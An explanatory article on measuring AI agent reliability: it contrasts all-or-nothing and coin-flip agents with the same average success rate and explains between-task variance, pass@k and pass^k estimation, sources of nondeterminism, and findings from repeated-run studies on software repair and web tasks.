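# What an AI agent's average success rate hides: whether its failures are repeatable, random or foreseeable

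## Two agents with the same 50 percent success rate

An AI agent is a language model (a program that writes text one small piece at a time) connected to a set of tools and to a surrounding program, called a harness or scaffold, that lets it act. The harness gives the model a request, runs the commands the model writes, returns the results, and repeats this loop until the model stops or the budget runs out. Developers build agents to repair software, fill in web forms and handle customers' refunds. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, provides a plain vocabulary for testing agents. A test of an agent covers both the model and the harness.

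A task is one piece of work with fixed inputs and a criterion for success, such as "repair this bug so that these checks pass". A run, or trial, is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. A grader, which may be code, a second language model with scoring instructions, or a person, decides whether the run passed. If an agent says it has booked a flight, a good grader looks for the reservation in the airline's database instead of relying on the agent's claim. The success rate is the share of runs that pass, averaged over all the tasks in a set. A shared set of tasks is usually called a benchmark.

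Graders make mistakes too. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model first scored 42 percent on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found several faults in the test, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991 and further digits. After the team fixed these faults and moved the model to a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95 percent. So a success rate depends on the tasks and the grader as well as the agent.

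### One hundred tasks, four runs each

Suppose two agents each run every task in a 100-task benchmark four times. Agent A, the all-or-nothing agent, passes the same 50 tasks every time and fails the other 50 every time. Agent B, the coin-flip agent, has an independent 50 percent chance of passing each task on each run. Both have a success rate of 50 percent, and real agents fall between these extremes.

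The results can be laid out as a grid, with one column for each task and one row for each run. In A's grid, 50 columns contain only passes and 50 contain only failures, so all four rows are identical. Each row of B's grid also has about 50 passes, but on a different set of tasks each time. The difference is clearest in the number of passes per column. For B, the 16 possible sequences of passes and failures in a column are equally likely. One has four passes, one has four failures, and six have exactly two passes.

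| Passes in four runs | Agent A: number of tasks | Agent B: number of tasks (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | about 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 25 |
| 2 | 0 | about 38 |
| 3 | 0 | 25 |
| 4 | 50 | about 6 |

Most benchmark scores come from a single run per task, so the tester sees only one row of the grid. One row cannot distinguish the two agents, because any row B produces could also have come from an all-or-nothing agent that always solves the tasks marked as passes and never solves the rest. Further analysis of the 100 results doesn't help, because they don't show what would happen on a second run.

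A second row helps at once. A's second row matches its first on all 100 tasks, while B's two rows disagree on about 50.

A steady total score is weak evidence that an agent's individual results repeat. On 100 tasks, A's total never changes between runs, while B's usually falls between 40 and 60. On 10,000 tasks, B would score between 49 and 51 percent on nearly every run, because the chance results on separate tasks cancel out as the benchmark grows. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (Hajimiri, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about agents that operate websites, where two runs of one agent can reach nearly identical success rates and still disagree on a meaningful fraction of the tasks.

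### The success probability of a single task

What differs between A and B is the per-task success probability, the chance that a given agent passes one particular task on a fresh run. Write it as p_i for task number i. For agent A, p_i is 1 on 50 tasks and 0 on the other 50. For agent B, p_i is 0.5 on all 100. With enough runs, the success rate settles at the average of these numbers:

success rate = (p_1 + p_2 + ... + p_100) / 100

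The average success rate is 0.5 for both agents. It is also 0.5 for an agent with p_i = 0.9 on half of the tasks and 0.1 on the rest, and for countless other lists of 100 probabilities.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) treats the success probability p_i as a fixed and generally unknown number. The outcome varies randomly between runs, but p_i stays the same. Its value is specific to the agent, set-up and grader, so a task that is nearly hopeless for one agent may be easy for another.

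A tester can only estimate p_i by running the task several times and taking the fraction of passes, and four runs give a rough estimate. A task with p_i = 0.8 passes all four runs about 41 percent of the time, which makes it look the same as a task that agent A always passes. Agent B's grid has about a dozen columns with four identical results, about six with all passes and six with all failures, yet B still has a 50 percent chance of passing a fifth run on each of those tasks.

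The average also depends on which tasks the benchmark contains. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent that succeeds with probability 0.2 on one task and 0.8 on another. If the first makes up three quarters of the work, the overall rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35, and a different mix would give a different rate. The mix changes A's rate but not B's. Someone whose work consists of tasks that A can do will see A succeed every time, and someone whose work consists of tasks that A can't do will see it fail every time, although both agents' published rate is 50 percent. B will succeed half the time for either person.

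Real agents fall between the extremes. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a test in which three models each attempted 100 database tasks three times. Sonnet 4.5 passed 65 tasks every time, failed 28 every time and had mixed results on 7. DeepSeek-3.2 and GPT-4o had the same result all three times on 78 to 79 percent of the tasks. These agents are closer to A than to B, though three matching runs don't prove that the probability of success on a task is 0 or 1.

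### Why the same agent can end differently on the same task

Language models usually don't do the same thing twice when given the same input, and the simplest reason is that their makers build chance into them. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely one, so in theory the randomness disappears.

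In practice, a model can give different answers to the same request even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports an experiment in which one model was asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, in the same words and at that setting, and gave 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

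The answers vary because computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control. When the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the result, all 1,000 answers were identical.

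A model computes each token from the text before it, including what it has already written, and an agent also runs commands and reads their results, so a difference of one token can grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured where pairs of runs on the same programming task first diverged. For one model, the median was the fifth token at its usual temperature and the 56th at temperature 0, which is still very near the start.

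In one pair of runs they describe, the task was to change a component of Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites, so that a program could step through its pages one by one. At temperature 0, the two runs shared their first 93 tokens. Then one planned to search for the component and the other planned to check the source code. The first run searched a single file, whose location it had assumed, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed. We can't tell from one pair whether the difference in wording decided the result, since a lot happened afterwards, but the runs differed very little when they separated.

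Other causes lie outside the model. Hajimiri and colleagues note that slow pages, timeouts and occasional server errors can make a web agent fail even when its decisions are sound. How testers count such events affects p_i. Hajimiri and colleagues reran a task when a network fault or browser crash had caused the failure. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, instead counted every timeout and unrecoverable error as a wrong answer, because a user would meet those failures too. Both choices are defensible, but they would give the same agent different probabilities.

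Starting every run from the same state doesn't remove the variation either. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work in business software, restores the software to an identical state before each run, yet one agent's score on a single task ranged from zero to 0.679 of the available points. On a task about reimbursing expenses, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another.

Shared surroundings can also make results look more repeatable than they are. If the test machine has too little memory for a task, every run at it fails, and the column looks like one of agent A's consistent failures even though the agent has little to do with it. Repeated runs are also informative only if each starts clean, because leftovers from earlier runs can help the agent. Anthropic found that this had happened on some internal tests, where Claude could read the project's history and see what previous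 attempts had done.

Testing agents that talk to customers adds another source of chance. Testers usually can't hire a person for every conversation, so a second language model plays the customer, and it words its replies differently each time. The grader may also vary if it is a language model. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) repeated the full test three times, each with a fresh environment, simulated user and agent. The success rates had a standard deviation (the typical distance from their mean) of 1.21 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. When the grading model scored the same finished runs three times, the rates still varied by 0.95 and 0.79 points. A good part of the small variation in overall success rates may therefore come from the grader, and these rates don't show how many individual tasks changed result.

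### Three questions that the average leaves open

The 50 percent figure appears most often in a measure of progress from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. METR estimates how long human experts need for each task, fits a curve to the agent's results by task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

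A reader may take a two-hour horizon to mean that the agent can do half of all two-hour tasks, like agent A, or that it has an even chance on each of them, like agent B. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* places the truth "somewhere in between". Finding out where requires knowing how consistently the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.

Only further runs of the same tasks can show whether an agent's outcomes repeat. Statisticians summarize the result as the between-task share, the fraction of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. It is 1 for agent A and 0 for agent B. Benchmark reports often give pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

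A's failures repeat perfectly, but that alone doesn't make them foreseeable. If all 50 involve reading scanned documents, a user will learn to expect them after a few bad experiences. If they follow no pattern that a person can see, a new task is as likely to fail with A as with B. The agents then differ only on later runs, when A repeats its first result and B may not. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws a similar line between consistency, which is whether a system behaves the same way when run repeatedly under identical conditions, and predictability, which is whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, an ability that even a highly consistent agent may lack.

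Retrying a task that A has failed wastes money, so the user gains more by giving A the right tasks. The choice of task makes no difference with B, but retrying helps a lot because only about 6 tasks in 100 would fail four times in a row. The user still has to be able to tell which attempts succeeded, and for some work that is as hard as doing the job. METR (2026) cautions that a 50 percent horizon of a given number of hours doesn't mean people can hand over every shorter task, because some tasks that demand reliability and are hard to check are only worth automating when the success probability is at least 98 percent.

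## Separating differences between tasks from chance between runs

An evaluator who runs each task at least twice can use simple algebra to split the variation in outcomes into a part due to differences between tasks and a part due to chance.

Milletarì and Kundu describe the model behind this algebra as a hierarchy. Each scenario, such as retail or banking support, has its own tools and starting data. It contains many tasks, and the agent runs each task several times. Picking a task fixes the success probability p_i, and the agent then passes each run with that probability. Results therefore vary both because p_i differs between tasks and because each run is subject to chance.

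### The two parts of the variance

Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The variance of a set of numbers is the average of their squared distances from the mean. If a fraction p of the outcomes are passes, the mean is p, each pass lies 1 − p away from it and each failure lies p away. The variance is therefore

p × (1 − p)^2 + (1 − p) × p^2 = p(1 − p)

At a 50 percent success rate, this is 0.25 for the all-or-nothing agent A, for the coin-flip agent B and for every agent in between.

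The same formula applies to a single task. Repeated runs of task i have a variance of p_i(1 − p_i), which is 0.25 when p_i is 0.5, 0.09 when p_i is 0.9, and zero when p_i is 0 or 1. Write E[...] for the average over all the tasks in the set. The average variance between runs of the same task is then

E[p_i(1 − p_i)] = p − E[p_i^2]

The probabilities also differ from task to task. Their variance is the average of their squares minus the square of their average:

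Var(p_i) = E[p_i^2] − p^2

Adding these two equations cancels E[p_i^2] and leaves p − p^2 on the right, which is p(1 − p). So

p(1 − p) = E[p_i(1 − p_i)] + Var(p_i)

The total variance is the variance from chance between runs plus the variance from differences between tasks. A and B both have a total variance of 0.25, but all of A's comes from differences between tasks and all of B's comes from chance between runs.

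*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives real probabilities for three programming problems. One attempt by Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs, had a 0.9 chance of solving the first, a 0.17 chance of solving the second and a 0.005 chance of solving the third. The average is 0.358, so the total variance is 0.358 × 0.642 = 0.230. The part due to chance is the average of the variances for the individual problems, 0.090, 0.141 and 0.005, which is 0.079. The remaining 0.151 comes from the differences between the problems.

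### The between-task share

Dividing the differences between tasks by the total gives the between-task share:

between-task share = Var(p_i) / p(1 − p)

Differences between tasks account for 0.66 of the variance in outcomes on the three Codex problems. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them for one real agent, which makes the between-task share 0.78.

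The share is also the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same task, which is how *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) defines it. The correlation is 1 for agent A, which always gets the same result when it repeats a task, and 0 for agent B, whose result on one attempt doesn't help predict the next.

The share depends on the tasks as well as the agent. Suppose an agent has p_i = 0.9 on half of its tasks and 0.1 on the rest. Its success rate is 50 percent, Var(p_i) is 0.16 and the share is 0.64. If the tester drops the hard half, every remaining task has p_i = 0.9, so the success rate rises to 90 percent and the share falls to zero. The agent hasn't become less consistent. Mustahsan and colleagues therefore say that a low share may mean either that the agent is inconsistent or that the tasks are too similar in difficulty. A share measured on one benchmark doesn't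 apply to a user whose tasks vary more or less in difficulty.

The between-task part also counts every difference in p_i, including differences that no user could have noticed in the tasks beforehand.

### How often two runs agree

Two runs of task i agree if both pass, which has probability p_i^2, or if both fail, which has probability (1 − p_i)^2. Averaging over tasks gives

agreement = E[p_i^2 + (1 − p_i)^2] = 1 − 2E[p_i(1 − p_i)]

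So the fraction of tasks whose result changes between two runs is, on average, exactly twice the chance part of the variance. A tester can therefore estimate the split by running a benchmark twice and counting the tasks whose result changed.

In *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer interfaces, an agent built on GPT-5 mini attempted 278 tasks twice. It passed 52.5 percent both times, but 17.3 percent of the tasks changed result. Half of 0.173, or 0.087, estimates the variance due to chance between runs. The total variance is 0.525 × 0.475 = 0.249, so chance accounts for about 35 percent of it and differences between tasks for about 65 percent.

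Agreement is easy to explain to a non-specialist, but it depends heavily on the success rate. Two runs of an agent with p_i = 0.9 on every task agree on 0.81 + 0.01 = 82 percent of tasks. Agreement is also 82 percent for an agent with p_i = 0.9 on half of the tasks and 0.1 on the rest, even though its results depend strongly on the task and the first agent's don't depend on it at all. The between-task share is 0 for the first agent and 0.64 for the second, because it compares the disagreement between runs with the amount that chance alone would produce at the agent's average success rate.

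Mustahsan and colleagues illustrate the same point with two agents that both score 73 percent, the first with a share of 0.66 and the second with 0.30. By the formulas above, two runs of the first agent would agree on about 87 percent of tasks, and two runs of the second on about 72 percent.

### Several runs in a row

The same probabilities also give pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k became a standard score for code generation after Chen and colleagues used it in 2021, though they credit it to Kulal and others. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of customer-service conversations, introduced pass^k because a company wants its agent to handle the same request correctly every time.

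If the runs of a task are independent, all k of them pass with probability p_i^k and all k fail with probability (1 − p_i)^k. Over a whole benchmark,

pass^k = E[p_i^k]

pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p_i)^k]

Both pass@k and pass^k raise a probability to the power k, so the tester has to calculate them for each task before averaging. Calculating them from the overall success rate gives a different number unless every task has the same probability of success. For the three Codex problems, the average of 0.358 would give a pass@5 of 89 percent and a pass^5 of 0.6 percent. The correct figures are 54 percent and 20 percent, because at least one of five attempts almost always solves the easy problem but rarely solves the hard one.

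Bay and Yearick prove that differences between tasks always push pass@k below the figure calculated from the average, and *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) gives the same warning about language models that answer questions repeatedly. The same differences push pass^k above the figure calculated from the average. Codex solved 28.8 percent of a 164-problem test with one attempt per problem. If it had had that same chance on every problem, 100 attempts at each would almost certainly have solved them all, but they solved 70.2 percent.

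The case k = 2 links these measures to the variance. Since Var(p_i) = E[p_i^2] − p^2,

pass^2 = p^2 + Var(p_i)

Two runs per task are therefore enough to estimate Var(p_i), the variance of the success probabilities across tasks. The estimate is the share of tasks passed in both runs minus the square of the average success rate. Agents A and B both have a success rate of 0.5, whose square is 0.25. A passes half of its tasks twice, which gives an estimated variance of 0.25, while B passes a quarter of its tasks twice, which gives 0.

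The table compares three agents that each succeed on 50 percent of runs. One agent's success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across its tasks.

| Agent | Two runs agree | pass^5 | pass@5 | Between-task share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing (A) | 100% | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 83.3% | 1/3 |
| Coin-flip (B) | 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% | 0 |

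When the probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average of p_i^k is 1/(k + 1), which gives the middle row. All five runs succeed on a sixth of the tasks, and at least one of the five succeeds on five sixths. Agent B has the best pass@5 and the worst pass^5, and A has the reverse, so looking at only one measure can mislead.

### What two runs leave open

Two runs per task show how much success probabilities vary between tasks, but not how they are distributed. Suppose two more agents have the same 50 percent success rate and share of one third as the agent in the middle row of the table. One has p_i = 0.79 on half of its tasks and 0.21 on the rest. The other always passes a sixth of its tasks, always fails a sixth, and has a 50 percent chance on the remaining two thirds. With two runs per task, all three agents would produce the same expected counts. But pass@20 is 99.6 percent for the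 agent with 0.79 and 0.21, 95.2 percent for the agent in the table, whose probabilities are evenly spread, and 83.3 percent for the one that always fails a sixth of its tasks. Someone deciding how many retries to pay for would need to know which agent they had.

More runs per task show in more detail how success probabilities vary across tasks. *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) shows that t runs per task are enough to estimate the averages of p_i, p_i^2 and so on up to p_i^t, which are pass^1 up to pass^t. It uses these averages to reconstruct the set of probabilities, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) traces this estimation problem to Lord's work on psychological tests in the 1960s, and describes the usual difficulty as having many individuals but few observations of each.

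### How far the total score moves

The score for the whole benchmark carries some of this information too. Suppose a tester runs all M tasks once, then does it again. Each task adds its own variance, p_i(1 − p_i), to the number of passes. The score is that number divided by M, and dividing by M divides the variance by M^2. So

variance of the score between reruns = (sum of p_i(1 − p_i)) / M^2

For agent B on 500 tasks, the variance of the score is 500 × 0.25 / 250,000 = 0.0005. The square root is 0.022, so the score typically varies by about 2.2 percentage points. The score of the agent with evenly spread probabilities varies by about 1.8 points, and agent A's score doesn't vary at all.

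In principle, a tester who has only the total scores from several reruns can estimate how much of the variance in task results comes from differences between tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues ran one agent ten times on 500 tasks, and it scored 34.4 percent on average with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the agent had had the same chance of success on every task, the standard deviation would have been 2.1 points. Squaring the ratio of the two suggests that chance accounts for about half of the variance and differences between tasks for the rest. This estimate is weak because a variance calculated from ten totals has a typical error of nearly half its own value. Comparing results task by task gives 500 comparisons per pair of runs instead of one, so testers should keep the individual results as well as the totals.

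The calculation is more useful in reverse, when a tester has repeated runs and wants to know how much a score would move by chance. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, ran a baseline agent four times on each of 128 tasks. The standard formula, which treats all 512 runs as tosses of one coin, gives the score a standard deviation of 1.75 points. Using only the variation within tasks gives 1.01 points, because chance between runs makes up only 34 percent of the total variance. When the team repeated the whole session, the agent passed 97 runs instead of 103, a difference well within the range expected from the smaller figure.

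### Why a few runs make an agent look more repeatable

These formulas use the true probabilities, which a tester doesn't know. Estimates from a short series of runs are biased towards making an agent look like agent A.

The simplest mistake is to assume that an agent will always pass or always fail a task because every run gave the same result. With three runs, agent B passes a task every time with probability 1/8 and fails it every time with probability 1/8, so a quarter of its tasks give three identical results. For the agent with evenly spread probabilities, half of the tasks give three identical results, although there are almost none that it would always pass or always fail. Even with eight runs, 22 percent of its tasks would give the same result every time.

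A long row of passes on one task is also weaker evidence than it looks. An agent with a true failure rate of 31 percent would still pass eight times in a row about 5 percent of the time, since 0.69^8 is about 0.05. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, eight straight passes therefore rule out only failure rates above about 31 percent. Ruling out a failure rate above 5 percent takes 59 straight passes. Milletarì and Kundu point out that the usual formula for the uncertainty in a pass rate gives exactly zero when all runs pass or all fail, even though such results don't show that the probability of passing is 1 or 0.

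The same noise inflates the between-task share. Let c_i be the number of passes that task i gets in N runs. The observed pass rate c_i/N differs from p_i by chance, and that chance adds to the spread:

variance of observed pass rates = Var(p_i) + E[p_i(1 − p_i)] / N

Agent B's grid of four runs in the previous section shows the effect. All of its tasks have p_i = 0.5, yet the observed rates range from 0 to 1 and have a variance of 0.0625. A tester who mistook this for the true variance between tasks and divided it by 0.25 would report a share of 0.25, when the true share is zero. With two runs per task, the same mistake would give 0.5.

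To correct for this, the tester estimates the chance part from the disagreements within each task and subtracts it. For each task, the tester multiplies the observed pass rate by the observed failure rate, and then by N/(N − 1) for N runs, because the variance computed from a few runs tends to be too low. In B's grid, this product averages 0.1875 before the adjustment and 0.25 after it. Dividing by the four runs gives 0.0625, and subtracting that from the observed variance leaves zero, which is correct. Bay and Yearick give an equivalent formula that works on any log of passes and attempts. Chance can push the result slightly below zero, in which case they recommend reporting zero.

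Mustahsan and colleagues ran one agent, GPT-4o with web search, 64 times on each of 26 hard research questions. They estimated the share of variance due to differences between tasks as 0.428 from two runs per question, 0.382 from four and 0.304 from all 64. Their method calculates between-task variance from the observed averages without subtracting noise. If the true share were 0.30, this method would on average give about 0.48 with two runs, 0.40 with four and 0.31 with 64, so noise can explain the whole decline. A share calculated this way from two or three runs is too high, and the error is largest for agents whose results depend most on chance.

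### Estimating pass@k and pass^k without bias

Replacing p_i with the observed pass rate causes a similar error in pass^k. If a task passed three of four runs, both runs passed in three of the six possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.5. Squaring the observed pass rate instead gives 0.75^2 = 0.56. This is too high because it also pairs each run with itself, and those two results always match.

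Chen and colleagues avoided this for pass@k by counting groups of different runs, and Yao and colleagues did the same for pass^k. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. For a task with c passes in N runs, the estimates are

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(N, k)

pass@k: 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

The tester calculates these for each task and then averages over tasks. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions of the test they average out to the true values. With four runs per task, the unbiased estimate of Agent B's pass^4 averages 6.25 percent, which is the true value, while the shortcut averages 16.6 percent.

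An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. With four runs, the unbiased estimate of pass^4 for a single task can only be 0 or 1, so it is informative only when averaged over many tasks. The formulas also don't work when k is larger than N, because they require choosing k runs from the N available. Chen and colleagues generated 200 samples per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

Milletarì and Kundu derive the exact uncertainty of both estimates and apply them to a Qwen model before and after further training on business tasks. The trained model had a clearly higher success rate and higher pass^k scores, but by k = 20 the two versions' pass@k scores were almost the same. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that the training mostly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already sometimes do, which the success rate alone couldn't have shown.

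### Fitting a curve to all the tasks at once

To predict results for more runs than they have, testers must assume a shape for the spread of success probabilities across tasks. The usual choice is the beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable numbers, a and b. Its average is a/(a + b), and Bay and Yearick show that its between-task share is 1/(a + b + 1). Setting a and b both to 1 gives the evenly spread agent. If a and b are equal, the probabilities pile up near 0 and 1 when both are tiny, as with A, and gather around 0.5 when both are very large, as with B.

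The chance of each possible number of passes, when p_i follows a beta curve and the runs are independent, has a known formula called the beta-binomial. The tester finds the a and b that make the observed counts for all the tasks most probable. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) does this for each of several language models on 57 mathematics problems, then uses the fitted curve to improve the estimate for each problem. For a task with u passes in m runs, the average of the improved estimate is

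(a + u) / (a + b + m)

So if two agents each pass a task in all four runs, their estimated success rates on it can still differ. If the fit gives a = b = 1, the estimate is 5/6, or 83 percent. If a = b = 0.1, which is close to agent A, it is 98 percent. If a = b = 50, which is close to agent B, it is only 52 percent, because the other tasks show that this agent often gets four passes by luck.

The fitted curve also predicts pass@k for any k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) gives the formula and shows that, for large k, the fraction of tasks still unsolved shrinks in proportion to 1/k^a. If the probabilities are evenly spread, a is 1, and halving the unsolved fraction takes about twice as many runs each time, whereas the coin-flip agent needs only one more run.

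These predictions depend on the assumed shape of the curve. A beta curve has no separate group of tasks that the agent can never do, so it predicts that enough retries will solve everything. Bay and Yearick note that if such a group exists, pass@k levels off at 100 percent minus that group's share of the tasks. A handful of runs can't distinguish a task with p_i = 0 from one with p_i = 0.01, though over 500 retries the agent would almost certainly solve the second and never the first. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) examined a method that fits the curve to observed pass rates sorted into bins, and found that it consistently underestimated the true probabilities, even on simulated tasks whose probabilities were evenly spread. Fitting the pass counts directly avoids the bins. *Don’t Pass@k*, which also estimates underlying success probabilities, reports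 a range of plausible values with each estimate, which is useful when there are few runs.

### More tasks or more runs

A tester with a fixed budget has to choose between adding tasks and repeating the ones already in the benchmark. The better choice depends on the question. Milletarì and Kundu separate the success rate on this particular benchmark from the success rate on the wider body of work that the benchmark samples. More runs make the benchmark's own rate as precise as anyone wants. They can't do that for the wider rate, because the tasks might be unusually easy or hard, and repeating them doesn't change that. With M tasks drawn at random and N runs of each,

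variance of the estimate for the wider body of work = Var(p_i)/M + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/(N × M)

Increasing N shrinks only the chance part. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and got an average success rate of 48 percent. Treating all 400 results as separate tasks gave a standard error (the typical size of the error in the estimate) of 2.5 percentage points, while the formula above gave 7.3.

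Bay and Yearick express the same limit as an effective number of samples. For estimating the overall success rate, repeated runs of a task count as at most 1/share independent runs, where the share is the fraction of variance that comes from differences between tasks. This limit is three for the agent with evenly spread probabilities and one for agent A, whose second run is a copy of its first. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs in total, where the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs. Using 100 tasks with four runs each gives a standard error 68 percent lower than using 10 tasks with 40 runs each.

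If only the average success rate matters, the best plan is to run as many tasks as possible once each. Estimating how much of the variation comes from differences between tasks and how much from chance takes at least two runs per task. Estimating the success rate on one particular task, or how success rates are distributed across tasks, takes many more.

### What independence assumes

All of these calculations assume that runs of the same task are independent and have the same chance of success. The assumption fails if anything carries over from earlier runs or if several runs share a hidden condition.

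*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) works out the effect of such a condition. For example, an agent might pass a task 90 percent of the time when a search service is working and 10 percent when it is down. If the service is down on half of all days, the agent's success rate over a year is 50 percent. If the runs were independent, two in a row would both pass 25 percent of the time. But two runs on the same day both pass with probability (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 41 percent. A tester who did all the runs on one afternoon would see about nine passes in ten, or one in ten, and would mistake that rate for a fixed property of the task.

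*Measuring the Unmeasurable* suggests using the gap between the observed pass^k and p^k, the value that independence predicts, as a warning sign. On a benchmark with many tasks, ordinary differences between tasks also raise pass^k above p^k, and runs from a single session can't show whether the gap comes from those differences or from an outage. If an outage affects every task at once, though, the total score will jump between days by far more than the 2.2 points that chance allows on 500 tasks.

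The assumption that runs are independent can hold very well. Bay and Yearick analysed five sessions in which a small Llama model attempted 500 mathematics problems 256 times each. After allowing for chance, the success rate on a given problem barely changed between sessions, with a dependence of about 0.0007 on a scale from 0 to 1. But that model only wrote answers and didn't use websites, shared software or simulated customers, which can all change from one day to the next. Milletarì and Kundu assume independence in their framework and leave dependent runs to future work. A tester can check the assumption for an agent by spreading runs over several days and comparing pairs of runs of the same task. If two runs from the same day agree more often than two from different days, the same-day runs share something besides the task.

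## What repeated runs of the same task have found

Researchers have now repeated identical tasks with many agents, which makes it possible to place real agents between the all-or-nothing agent and the coin-flip agent. The simplest thing to count is mixed tasks, meaning tasks that the same agent has both passed and failed. The all-or-nothing agent never has any. If an agent has the same chance p of passing every task, its expected share of mixed tasks over n runs is

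1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

because the only other possibilities are n passes and n failures. At a 50 percent success rate, that is 75 percent of tasks after three runs and 94 percent after five. Longer tests find more mixed tasks for any agent whose results vary at all, so an observed figure means little until we set it beside this one.

With three runs, the comparison directly gives the split of the variance between chance and differences between tasks. The formula becomes 3p(1 − p), and an agent's actual share of mixed tasks is, on average, three times the chance part of its variance. Dividing the actual share by 3p(1 − p) therefore gives the fraction of the variance that comes from chance, and the rest comes from differences between tasks. With more than three runs, this step requires assuming a shape for the distribution of success probabilities, such as the beta curve.

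### Repairing software

The largest of these experiments, by Bjarnason and colleagues, used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problem reports from open-source software projects. The agent edits the project's code, and automated tests check whether it has fixed the problem. The team combined three openly available models with two harnesses and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 agents ten times on every task, for 60,000 runs in all. Across its ten runs, each agent's best total score was between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points above its worst.

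They give enough figures for two agents to count mixed tasks, which an agent solved on some runs but not others. DeepSWE-preview, a model with extra training in programming, solved 34.4 percent of tasks on an average run. Over five runs, it solved 15.5 percent of tasks every time and 52.9 percent at least once, so 37 percent were mixed and it failed 47 percent all five times. If it had had a 34.4 percent chance on every task, 87 percent would have been mixed. Devstral-2, a larger programming model that ran in a simpler harness, solved 63.5 percent on an average run, 49.1 percent every time and 76.2 percent at least once. That makes 27 percent of its tasks mixed, compared with 89 percent if it had had the same chance on every task.

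A beta curve that matches these figures has a between-task share of about 0.6 for DeepSWE-preview and 0.7 for Devstral-2. The cruder estimate from total scores in the previous section was fairly close, at about one half for DeepSWE-preview. The share is also the correlation between two runs of the same task, so it can be used to predict one run from another. With a share of 0.6, DeepSWE-preview has about a 74 percent chance of passing a task it has passed once, and about a 14 percent chance of passing a task it has failed once. For an agent with the same average but an equal chance of passing every task, both numbers would be 34 percent.

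### Web research and customer service

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* describes a Princeton University test of 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid 2026. Each model attempted every task five times. The tasks were 165 from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 airline conversations from τ-bench. The team excluded τ-bench's other 24 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in them. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model's provider allowed it, and they caution that this may make the agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

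The team measures repeatability with a score called outcome consistency. For each task, they double the pass rate, subtract 1 and square the result, then average over tasks. With five runs per task, five passes or five failures score 1, four passes or one score 0.36, and three passes or two score 0.04. An earlier version of the formula overstated the variance of five runs by a quarter, so every task without five identical results scored zero. Four outside readers spotted the mistake, and Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the dashboard that accompanies the paper, now uses the corrected formula.

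Like agreement between two runs, the corrected score depends on accuracy. If an agent has the same chance p of passing each task, its expected score over five runs is 1 − 3.2p(1 − p), which is 0.20 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 0.49 for one that succeeds 80 percent of the time. The least accurate agent on the dashboard, at 16.7 percent, has the fifth-highest outcome consistency of the 15, at 0.80, and much of that score comes from repeatedly failing the same tasks.

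Comparing each agent with the chance figure for its own accuracy removes most of this effect. Two of the agents are close to the 50 percent average that this report began with. One has an accuracy of 50.3 percent and an outcome consistency of 0.55, and the other has 52.8 percent and 0.73. They would look nearly equal on a leaderboard of average scores, but their between-task shares are about 0.44 and 0.66, so chance explains more than half of the variation in the first agent's results and about a third in the second's. The between-task shares of all 15 agents fall between 0.44 and 0.76, with 13 of them between 0.51 and 0.72.

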